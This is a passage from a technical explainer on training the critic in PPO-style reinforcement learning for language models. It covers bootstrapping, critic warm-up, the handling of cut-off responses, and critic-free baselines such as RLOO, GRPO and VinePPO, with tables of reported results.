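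| Two 30-billion-parameter models, 17,000 mathematics problems | Much higher AIME accuracy for both; with one model, the baseline stopped improving after 100 steps |
| 4-billion-parameter model, open-ended prompts with rubric scores | Faster learning and a slightly higher final reward |

On the larger set of problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy, while restoring normalisation did only modest harm. Showing the critic the reference answers helped here, probably because more data reduced the risk of overfitting.

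The rubric test is the closest of these to human feedback. A separate language model scored each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Showing the criteria to the critic raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy. But rubric scores have a known minimum and maximum, which the arctangent requires. Scores from a reward model trained on people's preferences usually have no such bounds, so an implementer would have to clip or rescale them first. KL penalties would widen the range of returns further.

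### Noise from single outcomes

At $\lambda_V = 1$, the critic's targets are unbiased but noisy, because each comes from a single outcome. Every token in a response shares that outcome, so a 10,000-token response supplies 10,000 targets but only one independent result. Li and colleagues identified a further problem, which is that the shared target penalises predictions that vary within a response. Bootstrapped targets would not impose this penalty in the same form.

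Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic's squared-error regression is less sensitive to this noise than a policy update is. A likely reason is that a lucky outcome moves the critic's prediction only slightly, and later outcomes from similar states correct it. A noisy policy update, however, immediately changes which responses the model writes, and therefore the data for later training.

This is why most of the recent case for bootstrapping concerns $\lambda_\pi$, but even there the evidence is mixed. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used λ = 1 for both policy and critic, with no KL penalty, and trained stably at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. But in *VC-PPO*'s tests, $\lambda_\pi = 1$ reduced performance by 12 points.

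Batch size may explain part of this disagreement. Wei and colleagues compared different amounts of bootstrapping across more than 1,200 training runs, always with $\lambda_V = 1$. They describe a method of estimating the policy gradient by two numbers. Its alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one. Its noise scale, $\nu$, is its variance relative to the squared length of its average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about

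$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}} .$$

Suppose bootstrapping reduces $\nu$ from 4,000 to 1,000 but also reduces $c$ from 1 to 0.9. With 100 responses, bootstrapping raises the expected cosine from 0.16 to 0.27, but with 100,000 responses it lowers the expected cosine from 0.98 to 0.90.

Their results for a 3-billion-parameter model follow this pattern. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks. A smaller α means more bootstrapping.

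| Responses per update | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

Heavy bootstrapping was competitive in small batches but fell more than a point behind in batches of 256 responses or more. The differences at the smallest batch size are within the noise between training runs. Moderate bootstrapping (α = 0.5) was best or nearly best at every batch size. In simulated control tasks, removing bootstrapping from the advantages gave almost the same scores as α = 1.5.

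Hu and colleagues updated their policy on 8,192 responses at a time. On this account, bootstrapping should help little with batches that large. The 12-point loss in the VC-PPO tests is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues wanted a lower $\lambda_\pi$ partly to learn faster within a limited budget, so slower learning may account for some of the loss.

### Bootstrapping at fewer points

Bootstrapping from fewer predictions also limits bias. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides each response at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.2, since these often begin a new step of reasoning. The estimate applies λ only when it crosses one of these boundaries and uses 1 elsewhere, so predictions in the middle of a step cancel out.

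With an 8-billion-parameter model and 4,096 responses per batch, this method averaged 40.98 percent on four mathematics benchmarks. PPO scored 38.76 percent at λ = 1 and 38.89 percent with the length-adaptive rule at α = 0.2. The two PPO scores are nearly equal, which fits the results of Wei and colleagues for large batches.

Gong and colleagues also prove that longer segments tighten a bound on the bias, assuming that segments are equal in length and that the limit on critic error grows exponentially with distance from the end. But equal segments did not help in their preliminary experiments. The benefit therefore seems to depend on where the boundaries fall, which the proof doesn't address.

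Coarser units can also lose information. Hou and colleagues treated each turn of a tool-using model as one step, with a single advantage for all the tokens in that turn. After 400 training steps, the two versions of this method scored 85.8 and 87.3 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8 percent for token-level estimates. Gong and colleagues' method uses fewer predictions in each estimate but still gives every token its own advantage, which may be why it avoided this loss.

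## Training the critic: starting values, a changing policy and cut-off responses

Stored values and target networks keep the critic's targets fixed while it trains, and setting $\lambda_V$ to 1 removes its predictions from the targets. The critic can still be wrong because it started badly, because the policy has changed since, or because a response reached the length limit before it could receive a reward.

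### Warming up the critic

Developers often build a critic by copying the language model and replacing its last layer with a new one that outputs a single number. Until the new layer is trained, its predictions are arbitrary, and so are the advantages based on them. Warm-up, such as the pretraining in VC-PPO, trains the critic on finished responses before its predictions influence the policy.

Yang and colleagues used warm-up for T1, the terminal agent described earlier. After each attempt, a program runs a set of tests, and the reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, this reward is the value target at every token, so none of T1's critic errors come from bootstrapping.

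Yang and colleagues took the warm critic from an earlier run on about 14,600 other terminal tasks with a reward of 0 or 1, and discarded that run's policy. In the main run, the critic needed only two rounds of recalibration before the policy began to learn. Its explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. A cold-started critic's explained variance began at −33.6 and was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps.

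If half of all attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, an explained variance of −33.6 means that the critic's errors have a standard deviation of about 2.9, although every true value lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the critic's estimates as a baseline then multiplies the variance of the advantages by almost 35.

This was not a controlled comparison. The cold critic trained alongside a base model on rewards of 0 or 1, while the warm one trained alongside a fine-tuned model on different tasks and the test-count reward, which may have been easier to predict. Those differences may partly explain the later plateau. They probably don't explain the very poor start, because the team's runs with a 27-billion-parameter model also showed an explained variance of −39.

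As described earlier, T1 uses the critic's pre-update predictions, so an attempt's own outcome doesn't affect its baseline. This also means the policy always learns from a critic that is one update behind.

### Starting from a constant

Warm-up takes time, and a much simpler precaution may prevent the worst damage. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones in the cloud. They used eight everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, and another language model judged whether each attempt succeeded.

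With a randomly initialised critic and no warm-up, the policy collapsed immediately. Thirty steps of warm-up prevented the collapse. Starting the critic's bias at 0.1 with no random spread, which apparently made it predict 0.1 for every state, also prevented it. The policy learned faster this way than with warm-up because it could train from the first step. Beechey and colleagues still recommend adding warm-up in case the chosen constant is wrong.

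The GAE formula suggests why a constant is so much safer than random values. If every prediction is 0.1 and the only reward $R$ comes at the end, all the TD errors before the last token are zero, and the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda_\pi^{\,T-t}\,(R - 0.1).$$

At $\lambda_\pi = 0.95$, the setting in these experiments, a successful attempt gives its last token an advantage of 0.9 and a token 100 places earlier about 0.005. The policy therefore learns almost nothing about early tokens at first, but their advantages have the right sign, as they would with any constant starting value between 0 and 1. With a random critic, nearly all of an early token's advantage comes from differences between neighbouring predictions, which are unrelated to success.

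A critic that always predicts the same value has an explained variance of zero, far better than −33.6. But explained variance is no help in choosing that value, because it doesn't change when the same number is added to every prediction. For a preference reward with no fixed range, the average score of a first batch of responses would be a natural choice.

### Better predictions, same reward

Yang and colleagues also tried to speed up the critic's learning in their 27-billion-parameter runs. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's learning rate increased explained variance from −39 to +0.11. A ratio of 30 shortened warm-up further, with explained variance first turning positive at step 30 instead of step 50. But the reward stayed flat at every setting.

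They concluded that the tasks and their tests were holding the policy back. When nearly every attempt at a hard task scores zero, a critic can learn to predict zero, and it will be right. The advantages are then close to zero as well, and the policy has nothing to learn from. A better critic removes noise from the differences between attempts, but it can't create differences that the reward doesn't record. This was one reason for counting passed tests instead of rewarding only complete success. (The main T1 run used a ratio of 15.)

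The team had also tried GRPO with the same tasks, reward and computing budget. The starting model solved 49.4 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks. GRPO reached 51.7 percent at step 10 and was still there at step 20, while its training reward fluctuated without a trend. PPO with the warm critic reached 56.2 percent at step 10, stayed between 55.1 and 57.3 percent from step 20 to step 60, and peaked at 64.0 percent at step 110.

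At the two steps where both methods have scores, PPO was ahead by only three to five tasks, and repeated evaluations of a single model can differ by about three. Nobody knows what GRPO would have scored at step 110. Yang and colleagues give three reasons for its weakness on long tasks:

- A group of attempts with identical rewards produces no update.
- Repeating each task leaves room for fewer different tasks in a batch.
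- Every group has to wait for its slowest attempt.

The first reason is less convincing for this run, because counting passed tests gives many failed attempts different scores. The other two apply whatever the reward is, and they matter more as the task gets longer.

### Why an accurate critic goes out of date

Suppose a critic has learned the current policy's values perfectly. In the earlier two-city example, it predicts 0.5 after "It is". Training then raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.8. The true value after "It is" becomes 0.8, so the critic's prediction is 0.3 too low. Its predictions after each city are still right, because the policy has no choices left.

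More generally, with $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty, a change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ changes the value of a state by

$$V^{\pi'}(s_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} A^{\pi}(s_k, y_k)\,\Big|\, s_t\Big].$$

Each term is the old policy's advantage for a token that the new policy chose. If the new choices are better by 0.0002 per token on average, the old value is 0.01 too low with 50 tokens left and 0.1 too low with 500 left. Critic drift is therefore worst near the start of long responses. When $\lambda_\pi$ is below 1, this undervaluation also favours shorter responses, as explained earlier.

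Asynchronous training adds a delay between generating a response and training on it. In T1, every response comes from the policy of exactly one update ago. Other systems send new weights to the generator while it is still producing a response. The beginning and end of that response can then come from different policies, so its return isn't an unbiased sample of any single policy's value.

Moderate delays may do little harm on easy tasks. When Beechey and colleagues increased the number of phones from 8 to 32, each update contained more old data, but the success rate converged to about the same level.

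### Updating the critic more often

Hou and colleagues designed Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO) for systems in which the generator's weights can change partway through a response. SAO uses one response per prompt and trains as soon as enough have arrived to fill a batch, so it never waits for a group to finish. Because it has no group average to use as a baseline, it depends heavily on its critic.

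SAO limits the effect of old data on the policy by dropping every token whose probability has changed too much since the generator produced it. In the mathematics runs, it kept tokens whose current probability was between 0.7 and 6 times the recorded one. Hou and colleagues describe no such filter for the critic. They pretrain the critic on a large set of responses, give it five times the policy's learning rate, and update it twice for each policy update.

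They also freeze the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and train the rest of the network. In pilot runs, the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the instability came from attention. Freezing those layers made the gradients smaller and smoother. This approach relies on the attention layers having already learned, in earlier training, to pick out the text that matters for predicting success.

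The ablations used a model with 30 billion parameters that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| No critic, average of the prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The second critic update raised the score by 5 points on BeyondAIME and by 2.3 on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Freezing attention added almost 7 points on AIME but very little on BeyondAIME. Each change probably helps, but which one matters more depends on the test. The extra critic update also produced clearly higher explained variance after about 400 steps, and SAO began to outperform an improved version of GRPO at about the same point.

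The last row shows a baseline going out of date. With one response per prompt, the last eight rewards for a prompt come from eight passes through the data, so their average reflects a mixture of much older and weaker policies. A critic can apply what it learns from recent prompts to one it hasn't seen for a long time.

Hou and colleagues also changed the reward during training. A writing model earned a reward only for good text in a preferred style, which changed from cute to melodramatic to classical. The reward recovered quickly after each change with the critic, but more slowly and to a lower level when the baseline was the average of the 128 most recent rewards.

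They blame the old rewards in that average. But if the batches held 128 responses, as in the mathematics runs, one batch would have replaced all of them. Using the same baseline for every prompt may have done more harm than including old rewards in it.

Repeated updates take more computing time, and a large critic could also start to memorise the 128 outcomes in a batch. Hou and colleagues tested only one and two updates. They caution that their findings may not transfer to smaller models or to ordinary RLHF.

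### Starting SAO without a pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic isn't public, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method without it in *Li2SAO*. Their version, LiSAO, starts the critic as a copy of the policy and trains it for 10 steps before the policy starts to learn. They compared LiSAO with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, once on plain mathematics problems and once on problems where the model could run Python.

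Ten steps weren't enough to prepare the critic. When policy updates began, its explained variance was about −3 on plain mathematics and −5 with tools, and it reached zero at around steps 30 and 36, respectively. At step 100, LiSAO was behind GRPO by 9.9 points on plain mathematics and 6.0 points with tools.

Bai and colleagues attribute both early gaps to the cold critic. The timing fits that explanation with tools, where LiSAO's training accuracy was behind from the beginning. It fits less well on plain mathematics, where the two methods started level and LiSAO fell behind only after about step 50, when its critic's explained variance was already positive. Updates based on the bad early predictions might have done damage that appeared later, but it is at least as likely that the group average was the better baseline for these short, single-turn problems.

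Their remedy, Li²SAO, begins by sampling eight responses per prompt. The policy trains on GRPO's advantages, which need no critic, while the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the average reward for its group of eight. An ordinary critic can greatly reduce its loss just by learning which prompts are easy. Subtracting the group average removes that shortcut, so the critic has to learn which responses to the same prompt will succeed.

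Some extra rules support this training:

- Groups with identical rewards are no use for the purpose, so the critic skips them.
- The critic's loss generally leaves out the opening text that a response shares with a response of a different outcome, since nothing in that text can tell them apart.
- An additional loss penalises the critic if it doesn't rate a successful response above a failed one at the last token.

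Li²SAO switches permanently to one response per prompt once the critic passes two tests for 10 steps in a row. The critic's explained variance on the centred rewards must exceed 0.2, and it must rank more than 65 percent of success–failure pairs correctly. The switch happens no earlier than step 60 and no later than step 150.

From then on the critic predicts ordinary returns again, so it has to adjust suddenly. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, but succeeds 90 percent of the time from a particular state. By the formula Bai and colleagues derive, the best centred prediction for that state with groups of eight is about 0.35, while the ordinary value is 0.9. Just after the switch, the critic therefore still has to learn how easy each prompt is.

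The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt on three years of AIME.

| Method | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 500 | With tools, step 100 | With tools, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Li²SAO removed the early deficit in both settings. Its 7.4-point lead over GRPO at step 100 on plain mathematics is harder to explain, because the policy trained on GRPO's advantages for at least the first 60 steps. Either the next 40 steps were unusually productive, or the lead came from something else, such as the treatment of old tokens or ordinary variation between runs. With tools, the three methods' final scores are within 3 points of one another.

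### What a cut-off response is worth

Training has to stop some responses before they finish. A model may reach its token limit in the middle of a proof, or a phone may crash in the middle of a task. The value target for the last token then needs a value for the state that follows it, and there are two candidates:

$$\text{target}_T = r_T + 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{target}_T = r_T + \gamma V(s_{T+1}).$$

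When a response is cut off, the critic's training target can assign zero value to whatever would have followed, which treats the cut-off as a real ending. Alternatively, the target can bootstrap from the critic's prediction at that point, as if the response were going to continue. This second option brings bootstrapping back even at $\lambda_V = 1$, because the prediction at the cut-off becomes part of the target for every earlier token.

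In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo and colleagues argued that the right way to handle a cut-off depends on why the episode stopped. If the time limit is part of the task, running out of time is a real ending, and the agent should be able to observe how much time remains. If the limit exists only for convenience in training, the critic should bootstrap, because the agent would have earned more reward had the episode continued.

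By this argument, a token limit that also applies when people use the model is a real ending, and an unfinished answer is worth the score it receives, usually zero. A language-model critic can also take into account how close the limit is, because the state contains all the text written so far. An agent that sees only the most recent screen may not have that information.

A crash is different because the policy didn't cause it. The theoretical objection to assigning zero after a crash is that it penalises every earlier choice, including good ones. It also adds a hidden discount. If each step has a 1 percent chance of crashing, the effect is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0.99: a 10-step method that otherwise always works is worth 0.90, and an equally reliable 30-step method is worth 0.74.

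Beechey and colleagues tested both choices on attempts cut short by outside failures such as crashes. Contrary to the theory, using zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate. They suggest that a predictable pessimistic error is safer than an unreliable prediction.

They report this result only as learning curves, without final numbers. Attempts lasted at most 32 steps, so the hidden discount stayed fairly small. The critic also trained at $\lambda = 0.95$ after its warm-up, so its predictions may have been poor. Bootstrapping after a crash could still turn out better with a more accurate critic or longer tasks.

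Bootstrapping at token limits has a more serious fault. Suppose half of all responses reach the limit and receive zero reward, the finished ones receive 0.6 on average, and the critic predicts the same value $V$ throughout. The average target is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5\,V$, which equals $V$ only when $V$ is 0.6, but the true value is 0.3. A response that reaches the limit gets an advantage of about zero, so training does not push the policy to finish.

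### Dropping cut-off responses from training

Many systems avoid the choice by leaving cut-off responses out of the policy update, on the grounds that the score of an unfinished answer is mostly noise. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found that leaving these responses out of the critic's training as well can be disastrous. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 open-ended programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$.

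| Cut-off responses | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kept for both networks | Reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Dropped for both networks | Finished answers improved, but almost every response came to be cut off |
| Dropped for the policy only | Highest reward overall, with one sharp drop near step 160 |

The reason lies in the baseline. Let $F$ be the event that a response finishes. A critic that sees only finished responses learns $\mathbb{E}[R \mid F]$, the average reward among them, which is 0.6 in the example above. This average equals $N / \Pr(F)$, where $N$ adds up probability times reward over all finished responses. The quotient rule gives its gradient:

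$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid F] = \frac{\nabla N}{\Pr(F)} - \mathbb{E}[R \mid F]\,\frac{\nabla \Pr(F)}{\Pr(F)} = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid F])\,\nabla \log \pi \,\big|\, F\big].$$

The right-hand side equals the policy update when both networks ignore cut-off responses. Training therefore maximises the average reward of finished responses, regardless of how often the policy finishes. Under this objective, a policy that finishes 10 percent of its responses with an average reward of 0.7 scores higher than one that finishes 90 percent with an average of 0.6, even though its average over all responses is 0.07 rather than 0.54 when cut-off responses count as zero.

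A baseline normally can't change the direction of the expected update, because the gradients $\nabla \log \pi$ average to zero over all responses. Over finished responses alone they average to $\nabla \log \Pr(F)$, the direction that makes finishing more likely. If the critic trains on every response and learns the overall average $\mathbb{E}[R]$, the policy update becomes

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid F] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid F] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla \log \Pr(F).$$

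The extra term rewards finishing whenever finished answers earn more than the average response. In the example, the baseline falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so a finished answer with a typical reward of 0.6 gets an advantage of +0.3 instead of zero.

This derivation treats the whole response as one action and assumes an accurate critic. With a separate baseline at every token, the identity may not hold exactly, though the critic still learns the wrong average. Dropping cut-off responses only from the policy update also leaves some bias, which disappears as cut-offs become rare.

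### Weighting the critic's loss by noise

Keeping cut-off responses in the critic's training makes its targets noisier, and much more so for some prompts than for others. For the critic's last layer, Zhou and colleagues show that the average squared size of the gradient is proportional to

$$\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s).$$

Only the first term shrinks as the critic improves. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 on one prompt and 0.5 on another. Once the critic predicts the mean reward correctly for both, a typical gradient from the noisier prompt is ten times as large, even though the critic has nothing more to learn there. Such noisy prompts can dominate the update in any finite batch.

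EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, estimated from 16 or 32 responses to that prompt. A minimum on the standard deviation prevents division by zero. With 16 responses and a reward of 0 or 1, this minimum is 0.125, so a prompt that the policy solves half the time gets a quarter of the weight of one that it always solves. If the critic is flexible enough, the weights don't change the best prediction for any prompt. A more limited critic would lose some accuracy on prompts with mixed results, where the policy has the most to learn.

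The method also splits each batch into four minibatches when training the critic. Training software usually shrinks any gradient above a certain size, so one extreme response can shrink the gradient for the whole batch. With four minibatches, an extreme response affects only the quarter of the responses in its own minibatch. But smaller minibatches average out less noise. Splitting the batch without the weights turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse, while training with the weights was stable whether or not the batch was split.

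Zhou and colleagues compared EasyPPO with four other methods on open-ended programming (FrontierCS), mathematics (AIME 2024) and answering questions with a search engine (Search-R1). The table gives each method's best validation score out of 100. The critic in HL-Gauss PPO, taken from *Start Classifying*, predicts probabilities for ranges of returns instead of a single number.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
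|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, cut-off responses dropped for the policy only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without its imitation loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

Each score comes from a single run, so the differences of 1 or 2 points mean little by themselves. The best scores also don't show whether a method later collapsed. Every other method collapsed on at least one task, while EasyPPO remained stable on all three. The version that dropped cut-off responses only for the policy collapsed on mathematics and scored below ordinary PPO there.

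The best evidence that EasyPPO is stable comes from a repeat on FrontierCS with three different critic initialisations. None of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs that only dropped cut-off responses for the policy did. As in T1's smaller runs, explained variance was a poor guide to how well the policy was doing. On FrontierCS, the explained variance of HL-Gauss PPO's critic came close to its maximum only after the policy had collapsed.

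EasyPPO's weights require several responses to each prompt, so T1 and SAO, which generate only one, couldn't use them in this form. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating each prompt's noise in advance and updating the estimate during training, but they haven't tested this.

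## Replacing the bootstrapped critic, and when it is worth keeping

The practices described so far all keep a critic that trains alongside the policy. Developers can also drop that critic and judge a response by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt, sampling new endings for it, or using a critic that they trained beforehand and then froze.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

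REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) generates $K$ responses to each prompt, with total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j .$$

GRPO, which appeared in several earlier comparisons, subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar R$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma} .$$

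Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Neither method has a critic, so there are no value targets and no bootstrapping. The table shows a worked example with an invented group of four responses, scored by a reward model.

| Response | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.33 | +1.63 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

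RLOO's baseline doesn't bias the policy update, because the other responses don't depend on the tokens in the response being scored. GRPO's average includes that response's own reward, but Lambert shows that this only changes the scale of the advantage. Response A is 1.0 above the group average, and multiplying by $K/(K-1)$, here 4/3, gives RLOO's advantage of 1.33.

Dividing by $\sigma$ has a larger effect, because it gives prompts with nearly equal rewards as much weight as prompts with large differences. GRPO would turn reward-model scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.01 into advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1, even though the differences might be noise. With rewards of 0 or 1 and at most 16 responses, the standard deviation of a group containing both rewards is at least 0.24, which limits the problem, but preference scores have no such minimum. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

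When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the reward is 0 or 1, this happens with probability

$$p^K + (1-p)^K .$$

In groups of four, the responses all succeed or all fail 12.5 percent of the time at $p = 0.5$ and 66 percent at $p = 0.9$, which makes their group-relative advantages zero. A critic that predicted 0.9 would still give each success an advantage of +0.1 at $\lambda_\pi = 1$.

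Group baselines also don't distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a response. If a good answer contains one false sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely along with the rest. Only comparisons with other answers, over many prompts, can reverse this.

### Early results with preference rewards

*Back to Basics* compared RLOO with PPO in ordinary RLHF, using reward models trained on preferences. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to a reference answer. The starting models, Pythia and Llama, have about 7 billion parameters each.

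| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a critic as baseline, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Moving average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The second row keeps a critic but removes bootstrapping. It also removes PPO's clipping, which made little difference in the same study. With Llama, these changes account for 20 of the 32 points between PPO and four-response RLOO. On summaries, they account for only about 3 of 10 points, and most of the gain came from comparing responses to the same prompt. In a separate test, PPO's reward fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

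The Llama result may overstate the case against PPO in general. PPO's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for four-response RLOO, so this may have been an unusually poor PPO run. Critic errors can shorten answers when $\lambda_\pi$ is below 1, but *Back to Basics* didn't measure the critic's accuracy.

### Sampling fresh continuations

A group baseline estimates the value of the prompt and uses that estimate throughout the response. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) instead estimates a new value at each reasoning step. The current policy completes the partial answer nine times independently, and the average reward of those completions is the value estimate. The advantage of a step is the average after it minus the average before it. If four of nine completions succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, every token in that step gets an advantage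 of +0.44. The policy doesn't train on these completions.

This advantage has the form of a one-step TD error, which would be badly biased if the values came from an inaccurate critic. Sampled averages are also inaccurate, but their errors average to zero at every state, so by the earlier formula for policy bias they add only noise.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, with rewards of 0 or 1. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they estimated reference values from 256 endings and counted an estimate as correct if it came within 0.05 of the reference. The PPO critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65 percent, while the sampled estimates were 70 to 90 percent accurate throughout training.

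This measure favours states whose outcome is almost certain. An estimate from nine endings can only be a multiple of 1/9, so it always counts as wrong for a state with a reference value of 0.5. The high accuracy therefore means that most states were close to certain success or failure.

Testing how well the critic ranks possible next steps is more informative about the policy update. Given five possible next steps, PPO's critic picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training. Yet critics in these experiments had explained variances of 0.7 to 0.9, even when measured against the reference values. A critic can score that well by learning which problems are easy, without learning which step to take.

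The PPO baseline used $\lambda = 1$, the best setting in a search from 0.95 to 1, so bootstrapping did not cause its critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantages also include all the randomness of the rest of the response, which VinePPO largely averages out. The comparison therefore measures the combined benefit of accurate values and less noisy advantages.

| Model size | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps to match PPO's best accuracy | Reduction in time |
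|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| 7 billion | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller model, the average step times imply a speed-up of about 1.9 times, not 3.0, so the size of the speed-up is less certain. VinePPO also avoids the 112 gigabytes of memory needed to train a 7-billion-parameter critic.

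The method would need much more computation for longer responses. If a response has $n$ equal steps, generating nine endings from the start of each step produces about $9(n+1)/2$ times as much text as the response itself, or about 50 times for ten steps and 450 times for a hundred. Responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. The method is harder still to apply to tasks that involve tools, because repeating the text doesn't restore the files or web pages that an agent has changed.

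### Pretraining a critic and freezing it

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, keep a critic but stop training it before the policy starts to learn. Their method is called decoupled value policy optimization. (It is unrelated to the *DVPO* paper mentioned earlier, which has the same initials.)

The critic trains on the same kind of data as a reward model, which is answers from several language models with scores or preferences. It learns to predict the return after each token, using one-step TD targets, so it still bootstraps, but on a fixed dataset and before any policy update. The critic also receives a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, to help it infer how that policy behaves.

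During policy training, the frozen critic's prediction for each token is that token's advantage. No reward model scores the finished responses, so nothing corrects the critic if it is wrong.

The table gives results on two sets of open-ended prompts where another language model judges the answers. Higher is better.

| Starting model | Benchmark | PPO | GRPO | Frozen critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
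| Llama 3.2 3B, base | Arena-Hard | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | Arena-Hard | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Arena-Hard | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | AlpacaEval 2 | 19.6 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Arena-Hard | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 |
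| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | AlpacaEval 2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 42.6 |

The frozen critic did best in every row, though its lead was tiny with the 8-billion-parameter base model. It also reduced the time per training step from 23 to 13 seconds for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 70 to 48 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one. Memory use per processor fell by 34 and 23 percent, respectively.

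### Does freezing prevent critic drift?

The abstract of *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (ICLR 2026) describes the method as working "without critic drift". Freezing the critic does stop it from changing, but even a perfectly accurate critic goes out of date when the policy changes.

Suppose a policy can start a solution with algebra or with trial and error. The models that generated the critic's training data succeeded 30 percent of the time with algebra and 50 percent with trial and error. During training, the policy improves until algebra succeeds 80 percent of the time. A frozen critic may still value algebra at 0.3 and trial and error at 0.5, and so push the policy towards trial and error, which is now the worse choice. A critic that kept learning would raise its estimate for algebra, provided the policy still sometimes tried it.

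Huang and colleagues argue that rewards in open-ended tasks hardly depend on which policy wrote the answer. This is reasonable for a finished answer, but the value of a partial answer depends on which policy will finish it. They also argue that once the preference data are fixed, training a critic against a reward model adds no new information. Such training adds no new human judgments, but scoring the current policy's responses does show how well that policy now finishes its answers. Their formal result does not settle whether a frozen critic remains accurate, because it assumes that the critic stays close to the current policy's true values.

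A sample of the current policy's other answers could help the critic adjust to that policy, but only if the critic's training data included policies that behave similarly. Adjusting is hardest when the policy has improved beyond the ones in that data.

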